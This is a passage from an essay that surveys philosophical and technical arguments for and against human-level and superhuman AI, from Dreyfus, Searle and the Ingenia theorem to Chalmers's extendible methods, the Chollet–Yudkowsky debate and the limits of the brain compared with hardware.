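In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligent behaviour consists in applying rules to facts, so that a programmer only has to find the rules and write them down. He argued from everyday skill. An experienced driver brakes without working out when to do so, and a chess master sees a promising move without deriving it. Learners begin with explicit rules, but Dreyfus thought that with experience they stop relying on the rules and respond to the whole situation.

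He also argued that rules alone cannot explain intelligent behaviour, because applying a rule takes judgement. A driver told to "overtake when the road is clear" must judge what counts as clear. A second rule could define "clear", but its terms would need judgement too. In Dreyfus's view, people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of experience in a shared world, which make some features of a situation stand out as relevant. A computer would have to use yet more rules to search all its facts for the relevant ones.

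This was a good criticism of direct programming, the one route to human-level AI that Chalmers also doubted. It applies much less to systems that learn. A trained network can tell a dog from a cat in a photograph, although nobody can write down rules for doing so or extract them from the network's parameters. In this respect the network is closer to Dreyfus's expert than to the programs he criticised. The computer still follows rules of arithmetic when it runs the network, but Dreyfus objected to rules about roads and chess positions, and he did not dispute that a brain obeys the laws of physics.

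In 1992, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid his original objection, but he raised another. There are countless ways to generalise from a set of examples, and a network might not generalise in the way that people find natural. He told the story, possibly apocryphal, of a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. He thought a network could generalise as people do only if it had a body, needs and experiences much like theirs.

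Engineers do run into this problem, but language models have shown that a system without a body can learn much of what people find relevant from the text they have written. Physical skills are harder to learn this way. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith add material on practical intelligence, which they believe operates below the level of consciousness and grounds the rest of cognition. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim that no relevant training data for practical intelligence could ever exist. That claim is too strong, because even when people can't describe a skill, cameras and sensors can record them using it, and a robot can practise and learn from its successes and failures. Such data are much scarcer than text, so machines may take far longer to learn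 a plumber's job than a programmer's. This delay would matter less for a chain of ever smarter systems, because AI researchers do most of their work in text and code.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's objection, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is probably the best known. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in written questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote his answers, but he understands none of the conversation. A computer following the same rules as a program would do nothing that he doesn't do. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

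Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand any Chinese. His critics say that a second understanding would exist in the man's head without his knowing it. Philosophers have not settled this dispute.

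Whether smarter AI is possible doesn't depend on whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose someone passes in a request for a better way to train neural networks, and the man inside passes back a description of one. If engineers try the method and it works, they get a better network whether or not anything in the room understood the description. They can then give the new network the same request. Searle's conclusion, even if it is correct, wouldn't block any step in a chain of ever smarter systems. It does matter for whether such systems have minds, which Chalmers's behavioural standard leaves open.

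Searle's argument would count against a chain of ever smarter systems only if a system without understanding must perform worse than a person at some important task. He gave no argument that it must, and his thought experiment assumes the opposite.

### Complex systems and mathematical models

Landgrebe and Smith do claim that performance must fall short. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, although they are materialists and do not believe that the mind is anything nonphysical. Their argument has four steps:

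1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment. Such a system keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, and behaves differently in different contexts.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
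4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

Landgrebe and Smith support the third step with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The players' average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a typical player wins about as often as she loses. One win and one loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Almost everyone ends up with next to nothing, while a few very lucky players keep the average rising.

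Machine learning developers estimate a system's error on future data by measuring its average error on a sample. The estimate is reliable if the future data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that the past doesn't reveal. If so, even excellent results in training and testing don't guarantee that a system will perform well in the future.

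The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if a machine must model the human organism in order to do what humans do. Many functions don't require this. A pocket calculator adds without a model of anyone's brain, and an aircraft flies without a model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith contend that cognition is different because it needs the whole system to be working, and they cite the effects of drugs and neurological diseases as evidence. These cases show that a brain needs its parts, as a bird needs its wings to fly, but they don't show that only a brain can produce cognition.

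Landgrebe and Smith could drop the claim about modelling the organism and argue from ergodicity alone that no system can learn from the past how to deal with a future that differs from it. However, the same reasoning applies to people. Natural selection tested human ancestors only in past environments, and each person learns only from past experience. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can nevertheless respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. If so, a material system shaped entirely by the past can cope with novelty, and they need a reason why no artificial system could. They cannot appeal to the limits of mathematical modelling, because evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model.

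They make a related mistake about simulating a brain. They concede that a computer could calculate a complex system's behaviour if someone supplied the equations and the starting conditions. But they object that for a brain, this would mean specifying the state of about 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. This is a good objection to simulating a brain atom by atom, but not to coarser emulation or to methods that don't copy the brain. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But no human can predict one either, and a machine that coped with the world only as well as a capable person does would still be human-level AI.

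Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument against using the universal approximation theorem, which supporters of neural networks sometimes cite, as evidence that AI can reach human level. The theorem states that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. It guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that the function to be learned is fixed. The theorem is therefore no evidence that AI can reach human level, and the argument from learning has to rest on what trained systems have done.

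Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that record. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored around 80 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them, and evidence that several developers' models had memorised some of the solutions. Leading models scored only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out. Its makers built it partly to prevent memorisation, although Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. Memorised solutions raise a model's score on the older benchmark, but some of its faulty tests lower the score by rejecting correct programs.

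Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that bad benchmarks prove their thesis, and they admit that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist memorisation. They predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot handle sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message a user types is a new sequence and models routinely give useful answers. A weaker prediction, that machines will become unreliable when conditions keep changing for months, is still open. This is a reasonable worry because current systems have poor long-term memory, but whether engineers can fix that is an empirical question that the argument from ergodicity does not answer.

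### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) attempt another impossibility proof, this one based on computer science. They accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, but argue that finding the right computation by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time. They mainly dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

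They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can observe as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with a behaviour *b* that somebody showed in it. The pairs come from a distribution *D*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that humans might show in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would therefore look human with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|.

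Dr. Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that does slightly better than this:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

She only has to find such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some power of 1/*n* as situations become more complex. For example, if one in four possible behaviours is human-like, a program that produces human-like behaviour 26 percent of the time is good enough.

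The other conditions are also generous. The data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

Their result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, states that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every instance of it in a time that grows only as a power of *n*, unless a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe, but no one has proved, is false. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to determine, from samples of strings labelled 0 or 1, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.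 The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true. If repeated attempts all failed, the second would almost certainly be true. A fast solution to AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method exists.

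Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys", which look human in casual tests but differ from people in an enormous number of situations. They also rule out building cognition piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and combine the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole, which is impossible under the theorem.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the proof. At first *D* describes how humans behave, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A learning method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently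 computable function from examples, which computer scientists have known, in rough form, since the 1980s.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the right labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Every step still holds, so the proof would imply that no one can train a network to classify these pictures, which engineers did in 2012. It would also apply to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

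The gap comes from confusing a hard problem with a hard instance of it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its instances take impossibly long to solve. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable in a list so that a set of conditions all hold. No fast solution is known in general, but a computer can quickly solve even very large instances if each condition mentions only two variables. A proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable for human behaviour would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard instances.

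There is some reason to think that human behaviour is not impossible to learn in this way, because it has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a dog can appear anywhere in the frame. Labels that no method can learn to predict can come from something like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like this in general.

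One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can also follow scrambling procedures with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. If the data omit something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this is unsurprising and has little to do with intelligence.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct answer to this criticism. Guerzhoy notes that the paper and its first author stress that *D* must be efficiently sampleable, so it is not completely arbitrary. But this restriction still allows distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce. An account on the Dutch language-studies site Neerlandistiek (2024) of one of van Rooij's talks states the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such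 assumptions are one way engineers give a system an inductive bias.

When a formal theory of some mental capacity turns out to be intractable, van Rooij and colleagues advise psychologists to look for a small revision that makes it tractable and keeps its central idea, much as van Rooij and Wright had proposed earlier. The same approach also suggests a way around the intractability of AI-by-Learning. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, which suggests that the version of the problem that occurs in nature is much easier than the general one.

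Language models also provide evidence. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a program that chose each token at random would almost never continue a text as a person might, whereas trained models usually do. This is a narrow part of human behaviour, but the theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations, but a page of text, which takes thousands of bits to write down, is not trivially simple. They would answer that models still make countless errors on rigorous tests. That is true, but a model can make many errors and still do better than chance.

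Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Engineers may never find the right inductive biases, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. But even if their proof were repaired, it would cover only learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour. Someone who wants a better chip design or a correct proof does not need the machine to respond as a person would. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the system also learns whether its own attempts worked, which is information that Dr. Ingenia's samples do not contain.

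## Whether a designer can build something smarter than itself

Even if machines can match human cognition, it is unclear whether people can build one that exceeds it. Many people find it obvious that a maker cannot make something greater than itself. On this view, human engineers could at best build machines as intelligent as they are, and those machines could do no better. The intuition is much older than computers. The argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, rests on the assumption that a well-designed thing needs a designer at least as remarkable. If the same holds for intelligence, Chalmers's extension premise, that AI will lead to AI+, is false.

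### What a programmer orders a machine to do

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the intuition for computers. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, she wrote that the engine could not come up with anything of its own, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing (1950) answered the objection that a machine can never take people by surprise. He said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He traced the objection to the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, the author of a program would know all its results in advance and would have no reason to run it.

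The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* criticises Turing for turning a point about whether machines can originate anything into one about whether they can surprise us. The criticism is fair. A random number generator constantly surprises people, and Turing's own surprises came partly from his mistakes. Surprise shows that a program can do things its author didn't foresee, but not that the program can do better than its author could.

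Turing's other reply, about learning, is stronger. He estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program to simulate an adult mind, so he proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it.

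Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Lovelace's remark is still true of such a machine, since it follows its program. But the program's instructions are to learn, and what the machine learns depends on experience that the program's author may never have had. Her remark therefore doesn't imply that the machine can do no better than its author.

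### Variation and selection

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) that a machine can show more design than its designer gave it if it can use information from its own experience. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) explained how a machine can end up with more than its maker put in.

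The 1956 paper compares the intuition about makers with a belief that medieval engineers must often have held, that no machine could amplify a man's power. They knew that a man working a lever or pulley gets no more work out of it than he puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory. He supplies only the effort of lifting the coal, and the burning coal supplies the rest, so energy is conserved at both stages.

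Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in a similar way, because solving a problem means selecting an answer from many possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 can be encoded in about 73 binary digits. Ashby treated the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as binary digits, and calculated that they spell out this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The molecules spell out false equations just as readily, and a mathematician differs from them by rejecting the false ones.

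A designer can make a small selection that sets off a much larger one. Ashby's example is a man who knows two plumbers and decides to telephone one of them, Green. Choosing between two possibilities is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can specify what would count as a solution and let a machine search for it. Ashby built a small device of this kind, the Homeostat, which tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest in the centre. He had not worked out beforehand which settings would succeed.

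The difficulty is time. Suppose a solution has a thousand components and each can take a hundred values. A machine that has to test every combination would need 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, more than any computer could ever run. If it can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most problems fall somewhere between these extremes. Ashby also pointed out that search is much easier when small changes to a design produce small changes in how well it works, because the searcher can then improve the design step by step. Neural network training depends on this, and would be hopeless if it had to try combinations of parameters at random.

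Ashby's method also needs a way to recognise a solution, which is often much easier than finding one, as with a checkmate or a correct proof. But if nobody can tell a better answer from a worse one, the machine has no basis for selecting one, and a designer who judges the answers personally may reject some because they are too advanced for them to appreciate.

### Programs that beat their authors

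In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel (1959) reported that within 8 to 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features of a position that might matter. He did not tell it how much weight each feature should have, or even whether the feature was good or bad for the player. The program worked this out partly by playing against a copy of itself.

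Samuel's checkers program beat him, but even the much improved version described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) could not outplay checkers masters.

A machine can also surpass its designers without learning very much. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, and that the designer could easily weaken its play. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, which none of its engineers could have done. The engineers had written down, with help from grandmasters, what makes a position good, and the machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

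These programs are counterexamples to the claim that a maker cannot build something better than itself at a task, but they don't show that the product can in turn build something better than itself. Samuel's program played checkers better than Samuel did, but it could not write a checkers program. A chain of successors would require a machine that surpasses its makers at AI design.

### Von Neumann's threshold

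In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. He noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that products are simpler than their makers. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations evolution has produced more complicated ones. Von Neumann suggested that automata below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so.

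He supported this with a design for a three-part machine. The first part builds whatever a tape of instructions describes. The second copies the tape. The third makes the other two work in the right order and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself, including the tape. If someone adds a description of a fourth part to the tape, the new machine will have this extra part and be more complex than the machine that built it. Every machine descended from the new one will also have the extra part.

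This removes any general objection to a machine building a more complex one. But a random change to the tape, a designer, or some other source has to supply the description of the fourth part, and nothing in the construction makes that part useful. Bacteria passed von Neumann's threshold billions of years ago, and most of their descendants are still bacteria. Complexity in this sense is also quite different from intelligence.

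Turing compared minds to nuclear piles. In a pile below a critical size, the disturbance caused by an incoming neutron dies away, but in a larger pile it grows. He thought that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in return, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. He described such analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as proof.

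### Description length and skill

Information theory gives the intuition a mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A typical sequence of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself can produce it.

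Suppose that a program p, given some input d, produces the output x. Then

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c,

where c is a small constant. To see why, take the shortest program that produces p and the shortest that produces d, and add an instruction to run p on d. The result is a program that produces x, so the shortest program for x cannot be longer than that.

Suppose an AI system designs its successor without any outside information, and each successor does the same. Anyone who has the first system can describe the thousandth by saying "run this for a thousand generations". The only new information is the number of generations, which takes about ten bits and a little overhead to write down. Even after a million generations, the complexity of the latest system exceeds that of the first by only a few tens of bits. If a smarter system needs a substantially longer description, the chain cannot produce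 a smarter system.

The inequality is correct, but greater skill does not require a longer description. For example, a short program can start with the rules of checkers, some features of a position and arbitrary weights for those features. It plays against a copy of itself and adjusts the weights to predict the winner better. It makes any "random" choices by a fixed rule, so it receives no information from outside. It plays badly at first, but after ten hours it may play better than its author. Its complexity has hardly increased, because "run the original program for ten hours" describes the trained player completely.

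The program gained the result of a long calculation, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In principle, a few pages of code could play perfect checkers by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. A table of its moves would be enormous, but its complexity would be no greater than that of the code. High complexity doesn't guarantee skill either. A string of a trillion random bits has about the highest complexity possible for its length, but run as a program it would almost certainly do nothing useful.

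Real AI systems are not closed. They take in training text and the results of any experiments they run, and both raise the limit. The argument does show that a closed system cannot work out facts that do not follow from what it already has, such as the contents of a particular patient's medical record, however long it thinks. A chain of successors would have to get such facts by observation, which may be slow, but this limits where they can get knowledge, not how intelligent a system they can design.

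### Extendible methods

So a maker can sometimes surpass itself, but whether human engineers will do so in AI depends on how they make it. Chalmers's argument for the extension premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The argument has three steps:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
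2. If they have, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.

Chalmers thinks the second and third steps follow immediately from the definition, so only the first is in question. The argument still holds if the first human-level AI comes from a method that is not extendible, provided this soon leads to a method that is.

| Method | How one might improve it | Chalmers's assessment |
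|---|---|---|
| Biological reproduction | Genetic engineering, perhaps | Not obviously extendible |
| Brain emulation | Copy the brain more accurately | Not extendible beyond a certain point |
| Direct programming | Rewrite parts of the program | Probably extendible, as almost every program so far has been |
| Simulated evolution | Improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer | Probably extendible |
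| Machine learning | Improve the learning algorithm and train for longer | Probably extendible |

Reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but it is not an extendible method, because couples cannot have cleverer children just by getting better at it. Brain emulation could still help indirectly, since engineers could alter an emulated brain or study it to learn how cognition works. But these would be new methods, and someone would have to show that they are extendible.

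In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible route. Today's leading systems instead came from machine learning, which has fitted his definition well so far because better methods and more compute have kept producing more capable models.

A method can produce better systems up to a certain level but not beyond it, as emulation would. Language models' progress below human level therefore does not establish that the same methods will keep working above it. The scale Hendrycks and colleagues used to measure that progress ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so it cannot measure AI+. Chess and Go provide better evidence, because programs kept improving at both games after they had passed the best human players.

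The definition also requires that the method can be improved "easily". Engineers might always be able to improve a method but find that each improvement takes much more work than the last. This would not stop them from reaching AI+ eventually, but Chalmers's claim that it would come "soon after", meaning within decades, could be false.

Chalmers mentions three other ways to resist the premise. Humans might already be as intelligent as any system can be. They might be at a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like them to more intelligent ones. Or more intelligent systems might be possible, but the most intelligent system people can create might be exactly at human level. He thinks there is little reason to expect any of these. The third would be a strange coincidence if engineers were designing intelligence from scratch, but less strange if a system gets its abilities from examples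 of human work, as a language model does in pretraining.

The New Atlantis's report of the talk added the objection that no AI program so far had been smart enough to create something smarter than itself. That was true, but the extension premise doesn't require such a program, because people can get from AI to AI+ themselves. The objection is relevant to the amplification premise, which concerns what AI+ can create, but it was weak evidence there too, since none of the programs had come close to AI+.

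### Whether intelligence belongs to individuals

Chalmers allows that tools and surroundings can extend a mind well beyond what its brain could do alone. The AI researcher François Chollet used this idea to argue against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet thought most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers and science.

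Chollet concluded that civilisation, not any individual, will create superhuman AI. Such an AI would not be able to develop a better AI on its own, "no more than any of us can". It would contribute to civilisation as people do, and civilisation would use it to build the next one. He believed that this process has long been under way and produces roughly linear progress, which better brains will not change.

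Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered these claims one by one in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He first rejected Chollet's view that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns.

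He illustrated this with ways to predict coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession uses the earlier tosses, giving heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. After a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the first rule on the 73 percent coin, and it also does well on coins with any other bias. A person can predict more kinds of sequences than either rule. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, a person notices the pattern and predicts the next toss almost perfectly, while Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads. No rule is best for every conceivable sequence, but some work in many more of the environments that actually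 occur. This seems enough to answer the argument from the theorem.

Chollet also argued that if brains were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that humans are too alike for this comparison to tell us much. Suppose an ability requires ten genes, each of which half the population has. If the genes combine at random, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination effectively. Large new mental mechanisms therefore don't appear in single individuals. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but nobody could have inferred from this that humans wouldn't.

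The disagreement about civilisation matters more for the chain. Yudkowsky took Chollet to be assuming that when civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single system can get much further. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, are counterexamples. Yudkowsky also cited a game that Kasparov played over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum and were led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, which suggests that combining human brains is inefficient.

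Kasparov's games against the World team and Deep Blue are weaker evidence about AI research than they seem. The World team had to agree on one move at a time, while a research organisation can divide its work among specialists. AI researchers also need chips and have to wait for experiments to finish, constraints that chess players don't face. And although Deep Blue played without help, IBM relied on decades of published work on chess and computing to build it.

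Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. A modern engineer may be no more intelligent than an ancestor of 10,000 years ago but has far more techne.

Chollet is right that AI is a product of techne, or practical know-how, and this exposes a gap in Good's argument. Chalmers reasoned that if people designed the first AI+ (an AI more intelligent than any individual human), and it is a better designer than people, it can design something better than itself. But "people" here must mean an entire organisation, with its staff, computers and inherited research. An AI+ may still be a worse designer than the organisation that built it, so reaching AI+ is not automatically enough to continue the chain.

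However, an AI need not work as an individual. It can read the same research and use the same tools as human engineers, and its developers can run many copies of it. MIRI's reply notes that counting such a system as one agent or a hundred makes little practical difference. If the copies could do every job in the organisation at least as well as the people who do it now, with the same chips and the same access to experiments, they could together do whatever the organisation can do, including building a better AI if it can. Chollet is right that no single brain could build one, but that does not rule out many copies of an AI doing so together.

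Chollet expects civilisation to create superhuman AI and then use it to make more capable systems. But he denies that better minds will speed this up, and says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be about 50 times faster. He had no data for this figure, but it is hard to believe that progress would be no faster at all. He also concedes part of Chollet's point, since his guess implies that progress would speed up far less than thinking.

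## Whether human level is a natural stopping point

Many copies of a human-level AI may be able to do whatever a research organisation can do. But they would not produce a long chain of smarter systems if human level is close to the highest any mind can reach, or if progress tends to stop near it. Human level would be an odd place for a general limit, since it is only the level one species had reached when it began to build computers. But it may be a less arbitrary stopping point than this suggests, because humans build the systems, judge the results and write most of the training data.

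### Limits of the brain that do not bind a computer

An adult brain needs about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. It makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 percent of its energy. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. This partly shows how efficient brains are, but developers can make up for inefficient hardware by buying more electricity, while an animal's brain is limited to the energy the animal can get from food.

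But energy and skull size may not be the tightest limits. Hofman (2014) argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that heat and metabolism alone would probably not constrain the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. He also doubts that the width of the mother's pelvis sets the limit. He thinks the main problem is wiring. If every processing unit were connected to every other, ten times as many units would need about a hundred times as many connections. Large brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small share of the others, but wiring still takes up a growing share of the space. The long fibres called white matter fill about a third of a human brain, and Hofman's model predicts that they would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. He calculates that processing capacity would peak at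 about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume, and that larger brains would be less efficient.

Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. His calculation extrapolates from living primates to brains that have never existed, so the exact figure is uncertain. If he is roughly right, the human brain falls somewhat short of the best brain of this design, and the thickness and speed of nerve fibres limit the design itself. Computers have wiring problems too, because chips working on the same task must exchange data, but their signals travel much faster than those in nerve fibres.

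The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces in part, gives figures for how much faster computer hardware is than the brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor completes about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, and light travels at 300 million. If a signal must make a round trip between any two parts of a system within 10 milliseconds, a system built of nerve fibres can occupy at most about 0.11 cubic metres, while one that communicates by light could be as big as a dwarf planet.

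These figures compare components, so they do not mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. The brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. But it can carry out only about a hundred steps in sequence each second, which is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the last.

People also act on information very slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, whereas a person's overall throughput is about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the lower figure as the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. A typist who hits ten keys a second produces about 10 bits per second, because English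 is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. By the same measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, each about four letters long, produces around 400 bits per second. The comparison ignores the quality of the text, but it suggests that a machine able to write as well as a person could write much faster.

Bostrom's list also covers memory and lifespan. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, tire after a few hours and begin to decline after a few decades. A scientist may spend 25 years learning enough to contribute to a field. Most of what she knows is lost when she dies, and her successor has to start from infancy. Developers, by contrast, can copy a trained network in the time it takes to transfer a file, and each copy has all the skills of the original.

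Copies could also share what each one learns later. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their memories every hour. Today's language models cannot do this while in use, but reinforcement learning already does something similar during training, when thousands of parallel attempts update one network. Engineers can also alter a network and measure the effect within days, which nobody can do with a living brain.

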